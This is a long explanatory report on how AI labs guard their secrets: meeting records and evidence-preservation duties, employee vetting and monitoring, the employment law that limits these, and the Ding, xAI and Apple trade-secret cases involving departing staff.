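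Searching a room for devices doesn't prevent recordings that the participants make themselves. Many companies let AI software join their meetings, transcribe them and send a summary to everyone invited, including people who didn't attend. The software's supplier keeps the transcript on its servers for as long as its settings specify. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the plaintiff accuses one such supplier of recording people without proper consent and using their conversations to train its software.

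A court can also force a supplier to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order lasted until that September and did not cover enterprise customers, whose contracts were different. During that time, a company that had discussed its plans through an ordinary account could not count on OpenAI to erase those conversations when it deleted them.

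A lab can avoid outside suppliers by using its own model, on its own servers, to transcribe meetings. But this creates a searchable archive of its executives' most sensitive conversations, which its administrators can read and an intruder would want to find. For the most sensitive meetings, it's simpler to switch transcription off and have one person write down the decisions.

Automatic transcription has also made secret recordings more valuable. A spy with 100 hours of audio once needed about 100 hours to listen to it. Software can now transcribe it and find every mention of a product or person, which may be why the alleged transcripts in the OpenAI case matter as much as the recordings. A lab can no longer assume that routine meetings are safe because recordings of them would take too long to search.

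### The price of leaving no record

Six people can leave a meeting with six different ideas of what they agreed. If the proposal is written down, they can at least point to the sentence they disagree about. Otherwise, the most senior person's version often prevails, or that of whoever speaks to the staff first.

Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him about Altman, and that he had not verified some of it with the other people involved. In hindsight, he stressed the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters. Anyone he asked about his memo might have warned Altman, the chief executive, so he could hardly have checked it widely and kept it secret from him. The directors therefore had to judge serious accusations that few people had been given a chance to correct.

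Meeting in person most disadvantages colleagues who can't be there. They may work in another country, be on leave or care for children in the evening, when the informal conversations take place. A lab with offices in London and California has to work across an eight-hour time difference, and requiring important matters to be discussed in person favours the office where the leaders work.

Those colleagues still need to know what was decided, so the participants tell them. If each of six participants tells two more people, 18 people know the secret, and nobody has a list of them. With the illustrative 0.5% yearly chance of a leak per person, the chance of at least one leak in a year rises from 3% to nearly 9%. A document with controlled access might have reached the same 12 colleagues and left a record of who had read it.

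Relying on memory can also weaken a lab's case if it sues a former employee over a trade secret. Dated research notes in a restricted folder help prove what the secret was and that the lab took the "reasonable measures" the law requires to protect it. If the lab developed the idea entirely in conversation, the former employee can claim to have thought of it later, and the lab may have only its executives' memories as evidence against that claim.

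### Deleted messages and the duty to keep evidence

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing can replace that information, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company.

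The rule doesn't require anyone to write a conversation down. Executives who expect a lawsuit can discuss its subject in person without taking notes, but if they have the same discussion in a chat that deletes itself after a day, they may be destroying evidence. It is easy to make this mistake because the two can look very similar from a security point of view.

Google's internal chat is the best-known example. By default, it deleted messages in many conversations after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. After Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google left employees to decide which chats were relevant and save them, but many did not save them. Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the messages.

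That December, Donato told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic. Nobody outside the jury knows how much the instruction affected the verdict, but any company that deletes messages would want to avoid one like it.

Two other judges criticised the same practice without punishing it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and remarked on "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no penalty because it would not have changed his decision, but warned that a company which leaves preserving evidence to its employees does so at its own peril. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in a case about advertising technology that Google's conduct might deserve sanctions, but that she had enough evidence to rule against the company without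 them.

These cases were about competition law rather than AI labs' secrets, but labs have the same duty to preserve evidence, and several have faced copyright suits for years. A lab may delete routine messages on a fixed schedule, which limits what a hacker can find. But it has to suspend deletion for the people and subjects that a likely lawsuit concerns, and it shouldn't rely on busy researchers to work out which messages those are. In February 2023, Google began keeping the chats of employees who were under a duty to preserve them.

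A sensible compromise for a sensitive meeting is a one-page record of the date, the people present and the decisions, but not the discussion. The lab can keep it on paper in a safe, out of hackers' reach but available to absent colleagues who have permission to read it. A court could still order the lab to produce it, so whoever writes it should expect an outsider to read it one day.

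## Screening and monitoring employees

Locks and access lists keep strangers away from a lab's secrets, but a spy hired by the lab receives a badge and an account. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in its 2026 filing that it expected more applicants with false identities. American defence contractors face a similar problem. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) describes a warning from the government agency that oversees their security, which believes foreign intelligence services no longer rely mainly on hacking and increasingly use hiring, recruiting and professional contacts.

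### Checking applicants

An ordinary background check can miss an impostor who uses a real person's identity. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The impostor had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because it covered the identity's real owner. KnowBe4 noticed only when the laptop it had sent the impostor began loading malicious software.

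A lab therefore has to confirm that an applicant's face, documents and work history all belong to the same person. It can inspect a passport in person, check that the same person gave every interview, and call former employers on numbers it finds itself. Handing over the work laptop at the office also helps, because impostors abroad often have an accomplice receive it for them. Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, according to its job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator*. OpenAI offers some jobs to people working remotely anywhere in the US, including one for an engineer to help catch insiders, advertised as *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*.

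Identity checks don't catch an applicant who uses their real name but plans to steal, or an employee whom a spy recruits later. Prosecutors have not accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, of using a false name.

In a standard background check, employers confirm an applicant's degrees and previous jobs and search criminal records. In a financial check, they look for heavy debts, which could make a bribe tempting, or for income the applicant can't explain. These signs are weak, since many honest people have debts and a foreign intelligence service would prefer to send someone without any.

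Michael Evanoff, a former US assistant secretary of state who is now security chief at the camera maker Verkada, recommends going further at companies whose work affects national security. His recommendations, reported in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), include reviewing applicants' social media and, if necessary, giving them a lie-detector test. He would also repeat the financial checks after hiring, since an employee with no debts at 25 may be going through an expensive divorce at 30.

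OpenAI already has a programme of this kind for staff on classified government work. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* job advert describes a role managing their security clearances and guiding them through "reportable events", which under US rules include some foreign travel and contacts. The specialist must have top-secret eligibility and be able to pass any polygraph a government customer requires. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether either lab repeats the checks on researchers who do no classified work.

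Vetting files are also worth stealing, because a foreign recruiter can use them to find employees who are in debt or have something to hide. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Huxiu describes a test in which a security company, Cathedral, broke into outside software that Anthropic used for personnel and other records. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents had reached details of employees' pay and job offers. Anthropic said the test affected a limited number of systems and did not reach model weights or code. A lab can reduce the danger by recording that someone passed a check and deleting most of the information it collected.

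### What the software looks for

Once someone starts work, their laptop, accounts and badge produce records of what they do. In job advertisements, labs repeatedly name three kinds of software for using those records.

- Security information and event management (SIEM) gathers logs from across the company in one place. An investigator can then see that an employee entered the building at midnight and opened a restricted folder ten minutes later.
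- Data-loss prevention (DLP) inspects files when someone emails, uploads or copies them, and can block the transfer.
- User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each person and raises an alert when their behaviour changes sharply.

Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the lab sets its UEBA threshold at three standard deviations above the average, the software raises an alert when the engineer opens more than 70 in a day. If the daily counts followed a bell curve, an honest employee would trigger an alert about once in 740 days. Across 5,000 staff, this one measure would still produce nearly seven false alerts every working day.

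Real behaviour is also less regular than a bell curve, because people have deadlines and change projects. AI agents make normal behaviour even harder to define, since an employee whose agents read thousands of files each night may repeatedly look like someone stealing data.

The fullest public account of such monitoring at a large AI developer is about Google and dates from September 2021, before ChatGPT. The Information reported that when Google looked for people who were leaking or accessing sensitive information, it often focused on employees who were thinking of leaving. According to a person with direct knowledge, Google's security teams had flagged employees who drafted resignation letters, looked up internal checklists for departing staff, or searched an internal page for the cost of COBRA, which lets Americans keep their employer's health insurance after they leave a job.

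Other signals in the report related more directly to taking information. Google looked for employees who took screenshots on a work device while running an encrypted messaging service, and bulk transfers to USB drives or outside storage services could also draw its attention. A commenter on Slashdot called all of this standard at any large company with a capable security department. There is no comparable account of Google's current methods or whether it applies them at DeepMind.

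Google had a reason to look at people who were about to leave, since that is when employees have the most use for a private copy of their work. But a resignation letter is poor evidence that someone will steal anything. Such signals also become less useful once staff know about them, because a thief will write the letter at home, while honest employees will still look up health insurance on the company's website.

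### Who does the monitoring

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Reuters compiled these figures from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, which put most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports the figures as hires, but Huxiu uses a Chinese word that can also mean job openings, so the number of people who have started work is a little uncertain. OpenAI has also laid off some insider-risk staff, according to The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*.

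Some recruits, including people in Anthropic's "internal risk" jobs, come from government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council, a different role from investigating employees.

According to Anthropic's advertisement, its investigator sorts through alerts, analyses logs with Claude's help and conducts "sensitive interviews" of employees, for $245,000 to $305,000 a year. In an earlier version, Anthropic asked for experience in extracting evidence from phones and Mac computers. OpenAI wants its *Senior Global Security Investigator* to have at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, or eligibility for one. The investigator would run cases lasting several months that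 might involve employees, outside attackers or suppliers. OpenAI asked for only three years' experience when it advertised for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, according to Huxiu.

Even a large security team may not monitor the people with the widest access. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu said that security teams have no veto over executives. A lab could have its investigators report concerns about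 executives directly to the board.

### One hundred false alarms

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them malicious, and its monitoring flags 90% of malicious employees and 2% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 malicious employees and about 100 honest ones. Only about 4% of the people flagged will be malicious, even though the monitoring sounds very accurate.

| Situation | Malicious staff flagged | Honest staff flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
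|---|---|---|---|
| Five malicious, 2% false alarms | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Five malicious, 0.5% false alarms | 4.5 | 25 | 15% |
| Five malicious, 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| One malicious, 2% false alarms | 0.9 | 100 | 1% |
| Five malicious, and the lab applies a second, independent test to those flagged | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The share of malicious employees may be closer to one in 5,000 than five in 5,000. Google dismissed 36 people in 2020 for misusing their access to data, according to a leaked document described by Chrome Unboxed. Its parent company had about 135,000 employees at the time, so that is roughly 1.3 per 5,000. The figure excludes anyone Google didn't catch, and misusing access to look up an acquaintance's data, for example, is a different offence from selling secrets.

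A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first, but that is hard to arrange. An employee who is about to leave may draft a resignation letter, work odd hours and copy family photographs from a laptop in the same week, and the three resulting alerts amount to one piece of evidence because they all stem from the planned departure.

Each repeat of the test also adds false alarms. If the lab tests everyone monthly and the errors are independent, about 1,075 honest employees, more than one in five, will face at least one false alarm within a year. If each alert takes two working days to check, the lab would need about 11 full-time investigators, which may explain part of the hiring.

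Investigators should begin with records they already have, and look as hard for an innocent explanation as for a guilty one. The employee's manager may have assigned work that required the copying, or IT may have just replaced their laptop. Most cases should end there, before anyone questions the employee or mentions the alert to their manager. If the records don't explain the behaviour, an investigator can ask the employee about it without accusing them.

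To close the other hundred cases, the lab should record each explanation, restrict who can see the file and delete it after a fixed period, so that the alert can't affect a promotion two years later. The explanations can also help improve the detection rules. For example, a rule that flags everyone with a new laptop needs changing. OpenAI advertised for an insider-threat engineer to "develop, measure, and tune" such rules.

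### What the law allows

Employers in the United States have a lot of freedom to monitor company equipment. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but allows it when someone has consented, which employers usually arrange through a policy that staff accept when they join. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

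Vetting is harder because the law limits how employers can screen applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests, with exceptions that include some government security work, so a lab could not apply Evanoff's whole list to ordinary researchers. A company needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. California limits employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many people at a lab. It also generally bars employers from asking about criminal convictions before they make a conditional offer.

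Federal law also protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, which matters when a security team investigates critics of management. In October 2019, Google staff accused the company of building a browser tool to detect attempts to organise. Google called the claims "categorically false", according to TIME's *Google Accused of Creating Spy Tool to Prevent Unionizing* (2019).

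The next month Google dismissed several activists, citing data security. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former labour-board lawyer quoted by Fortune (2019), thought the case would depend on whether Google had dismissed other employees for the same conduct. A year later the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing two employees, while Google maintained that they had seriously violated its policies (Fortune, 2020). A lab that wants to defend such a dismissal therefore needs to enforce its security rules as strictly against people who haven't criticised it.

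**United Kingdom.** DeepMind is headquartered in London, where employers need a specific lawful reason to monitor staff. They must tell staff what they collect and why, and assess the risks to staff before starting any intrusive monitoring. Consent seldom counts as a lawful reason, because employees can't easily refuse. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, says in its guidance that employers may monitor staff secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime.

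In February 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because the company could have used a less intrusive method, such as identity cards. A lab in London that wanted fingerprint locks like those OpenAI reportedly uses would have to show that badges were not enough. That should be easier when the purpose is to protect secret research than when it is to record attendance.

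**European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the British rules are based, imposes similar duties, and member states can add their own. In Germany, a company with a works council (an elected staff body) needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Employers can check criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

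Detailed vetting files are risky under these rules. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million after managers at a service centre kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. A lab that interviewed researchers every year about their private lives could easily end up with similar notes.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the UK as well as every EU country, set out the main principles for monitoring employees in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in 2017. A company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him for sending them. The court ruled that Romania's judges had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. Secret monitoring will be very hard to defend in Europe, though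 a notice in the staff handbook won't make every kind of monitoring lawful.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Six days after the FBI arrested Alfozan, who is Saudi, Sexton (2026) used his unproven case to raise a question about all foreign staff in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Labs depend heavily on people from abroad. Jensen Huang has said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, according to a TMTPost report (zhangxinyue, 2025).

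There are serious security reasons to consider employees' foreign ties. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live in its territory, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born, although immigrants never exceeded about 14% of the population in those years.

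But a count of identified spies depends partly on where investigators look. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted, though some of the others were abroad, beyond the courts' reach. Prosecutors dropped several cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

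The campaign also frightened people who had not been accused. For a study published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were not a random sample, and worried scientists may have been more willing to answer. Even so, a lab that frightened its researchers this much would probably lose some of them, and the secrets they remember, to competitors.

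Even if foreign-born staff are much more likely to spy, nationality is a very poor way to identify spies. If 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 staff were foreign-born and each was six times as likely to be malicious as a native-born colleague, four of the five malicious employees would be foreign-born, but so would 1,996 honest ones. The lab would have to investigate 500 foreign-born employees for every spy it found. The behavioural test is also poor, but it requires investigating about 23 people per spy.

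Under the same assumptions, nationality adds some information to a behavioural alert. A flagged foreign-born employee has about an 8% chance of being malicious, against 1.5% for a flagged native-born colleague. But investigators have to check both, since more than nine in ten flagged employees in either group are innocent. A lab that checked only foreign-born staff would miss one spy in five under these assumptions, and more once foreign services learned to recruit people it wasn't watching.

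American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also mostly forbids them to favour citizens over refugees and recent permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX said export controls restricted whom it could employ, and the department dropped the case in 2025. British law also forbids discrimination by nationality, with an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security.

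OpenAI's job advertisement for a senior investigator requires eligibility for a security clearance, which in practice usually means US citizenship, while Anthropic's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator offers visa sponsorship where it can. The government can also impose restrictions by nationality. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, and the company responded by withdrawing the models for all users, according to Axios.

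A fairer way to address the security concern is to ask everyone with the same access the same questions about what could put them under pressure, such as relatives whom a foreign government could threaten, payments from outside organisations and large debts. These questions would still affect foreign-born staff more, but they would also identify a native-born engineer with gambling debts.

Employees will answer honestly only if they don't expect to lose their jobs over what they say. Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, similarly urges American government agencies to recognise the risks without making recruitment harder. A researcher who already feels under suspicion has good reason not to tell the lab's security team about a foreign recruiter's first approach.

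## When researchers leave for a rival

An employee can give a lab's methods to a competitor by taking a job there, even without debts, a grudge or a foreign recruiter. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, between a tenth and a fifth of recent hires leave each year.

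### Files and skill

Researchers who leave for a rival may use the general skill they gained at their old lab, but not its trade secrets. For example, people who helped to develop the hypothetical method that cuts the cost of a training run by 20% may use their sense of which experiments are worth running. They are not allowed to take a copy of the code. They are also not allowed to tell a new employer the method's exact settings, even from memory, because American law can protect a trade secret that nobody has written down.

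In practice, it is hard to separate a remembered secret from general skill. Suppose the old lab also tried ten other ways of saving money, all of which failed. When a colleague at the new lab proposes one of them, the researcher says it probably won't work, which saves the new lab a month of experiments. The researcher may not know whether that doubt comes from the old lab's results or from their own judgement.

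Most of the knowledge that moves between labs probably does so in researchers' heads. Copying files is risky, and code written for one lab's systems seldom runs on another's without someone who understands it. A dispute between Apple and OpenAI gives a rough idea of the proportions. According to the complaint summarised in The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple sued two of them in July 2026. A month later it said that at least 11 more had kept or used its information, the legal news service Law360 reported in *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. If all 13 accusations are true, they cover about 3% of the people who moved. There may be copying that Apple hasn't found, but nearly all of the 400 brought years of experience with them.

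### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer mentioned earlier who was sent to prison for stealing AI trade secrets, was hired in 2019 to write software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. Three weeks later a Chinese start-up emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files and founded his own company in China.

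Google had software to stop files from leaving its network. Ding got round it by copying data from Google's source files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. He spent almost five months of that period in China, where he attended meetings to raise money for the start-up. In December 2023, when he was in China again, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

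The indictment also describes how Google found out. In early December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the 500 files in the first account. Within days he downloaded those to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network activity history only after that, and found the uploads 19 months after the first one.

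A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the stolen material, which included details of Google's own AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding had told potential investors that he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology.

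In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts. The ruling described the theft, which Google's defences had missed for a year and a half, as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

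Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Chhabria also fined him $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

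### xAI's lawsuits against Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all the technology behind Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million for his shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, or did so within days, and he resigned on 28 July. On his last day, 1 August, he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

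xAI says it found the upload on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the copying and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. According to the complaint, Li admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. He also agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts. But he had changed the password to the most important account on the day xAI confronted him, and his lawyer said he could not remember the new one.

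These are one side's allegations, but on 2 September Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for an emergency order. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from having any generative-AI role at a competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Federal law doesn't let a judge restrict someone's employment merely because of what they know, which may be why the order tied the ban to the files' deletion.

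Li also faced a criminal investigation, so his lawyer objected that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself, according to *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). It is unclear from public reports how far the suit or the investigation has progressed since then. OpenAI says Li never worked there, according to Konduparty (2026).

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new jobs. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence, but she refused on the grounds that a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg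 Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's revised version concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed it too, this time without permission to file again. She ruled that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to take any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Konduparty adds that she considered questions about a candidate's past work a routine part of hiring.

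Lin ruled on xAI's allegations, not on evidence from OpenAI's files, so her decision doesn't rule out that xAI's secrets reached OpenAI. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explained that xAI needed to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. A lab needs to know this before it can sue a rival, but a finished model seldom reveals which methods its developers used, and the people who know work for the defendant.

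Courts can sometimes infer that a rival used a secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and another former employee of using its code at a new competitor. WeRide won an early order against them, partly because the competitor had progressed so quickly. That argument would be weaker against OpenAI, which had the people and computing power to make fast progress without xAI's secrets.

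### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple's suit against OpenAI tests what a company may ask of people it is recruiting, though Apple isn't a frontier lab and the suit mainly concerns hardware. Apple alleges that candidates brought prototypes to "show and tell" interviews at OpenAI, according to *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026). If Apple can prove this, the interviews went well beyond asking people to describe past work.

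OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit. On 16 October the court approved an agreement in which OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices that held it. The Dispute Index notes that the agreement didn't settle whether anyone had taken a secret.

OpenAI then made similar accusations. It told the court in October that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. On 27 November it countersued, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets and using employment practices to "trap" departing workers. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple denies the claims. A company that hires hundreds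 of people from a competitor and also loses staff to it has reason to want both strict rules on files and freedom to recruit.

### What a lab can do about departures

| Tool | What it costs the employee | How well a lab can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Little, unless it covers ordinary knowledge of the field | Well against copied files, poorly against memory |
| Exit interview and signed statement | An hour or so, and legal trouble if the statement is false | The lab can ask for a signature but can't ensure the truth |
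| Device checks | Privacy, if they include personal phones and accounts | Easily on company equipment; otherwise with consent or a court order |
| Paid notice period | Months away from research, on full pay | Well in the UK if the length is reasonable |
| Noncompete clause | Work in their own field for a time, possibly without pay | In the UK if reasonable; void in California |
| Retention pay | Unvested shares or bonuses if they leave | Automatically, but a rival can make up the loss |
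| Litigation | Legal fees, stress and perhaps the new job | Slowly, and mainly when there are copied files |

Confidentiality agreements are nearly universal and often very broad. The one Li signed covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which could include much of what an engineer learns in a year. Courts may not enforce a clause this broad. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms that would in effect have barred a securities trader, Richard Brown, from working in his field.

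Both Ding and Li reportedly signed statements that they had no company material left. The statements didn't reveal the copying, though xAI could use Li's as the basis for a fraud claim. An exit interview can still remind honest leavers of an old laptop or shared folder they may have forgotten. To catch dishonest ones, a lab should check every leaver's file activity from the previous months on the day they resign. In Li's case that would have been three days after the alleged upload, while he was still an employee.

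**Paid notice and noncompetes.** In Britain, an employer can often keep a departing employee at home on full pay until a long notice period ends, known as garden leave. A noncompete clause can also bar the person from working for a competitor for some time after the job ends. British courts enforce such a clause only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than necessary.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in the UK had six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. It said the company kept paying them during that time. Google said it used noncompetes selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote on X that staff contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape.

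A year of being paid not to work can set a researcher back, because their knowledge ages quickly. At the rate of progress cited by RAND, a given level of performance takes 40% less computing after six months and 65% less after a year. The researcher also misses a year of publications and of work on new models.

Paid leave is cheap for the employer. Suppose a lab trains a model every six months, its method gives it a $200 million advantage over ten rivals on each run, and each rival that learns the method removes a tenth of that advantage. Keeping a departing researcher away from one rival for six months could then save the lab $20 million. If the researcher earns $1 million a year, the leave costs $500,000, so it pays for itself if there is more than a 2.5% chance that they would otherwise have passed on the method in that time.

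California has refused to enforce employee noncompetes since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce them there, wherever the employee signed. A DeepMind researcher who moves from London to San Francisco could therefore have a noncompete that an English court would uphold but a Californian court would not. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationally in 2024, but a judge blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

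Retention pay works only while the employee would lose money by leaving. According to xAI's complaint, the company arranged the second sale of Li's shares, for $2.2 million, partly to keep him. He resigned three days after the money arrived. Shares that vest over several years give people a stronger reason to stay, though a rival that wants someone badly enough can compensate them for the unvested shares they give up.

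Lawyers said in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that lawsuits are becoming more common because labs compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for AI methods. A suit can also frighten people who have taken nothing. OpenAI has accused both xAI and Apple of trying to intimidate employees, though it has an interest in saying so. Still, a researcher who has seen a colleague lose access to every personal device may well hesitate before changing jobs.

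Labs can't lawfully stop researchers from leaving for rivals by agreeing not to hire from one another. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had made such agreements, in a case that covered about 64,000 workers.

### Does free movement help innovation?

Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompetes had helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, so its engineers had more reason to stay. California's engineers moved between companies or founded their own, and took what they had learned with them. Each company would have preferred to keep its own people, but all gained because ideas spread quickly through the region.

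AnnaLee Saxenian, who had compared the two districts five years earlier, put more weight on Silicon Valley's open business culture. Gilson thought the law had helped create that culture by accident, since California had adopted the ban in the nineteenth century as part of a general legal code, long before it had a technology industry. He also thought trade secret law was too hard to enforce to stop most of the movement.

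Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer later tested part of this argument. They found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than average. Rates were also high in computer clusters elsewhere in California, which fits the state's ban on noncompete agreements better than it fits a local culture. But they found no similar effect in other industries, where the same law applied, so the ban can't be the whole explanation.

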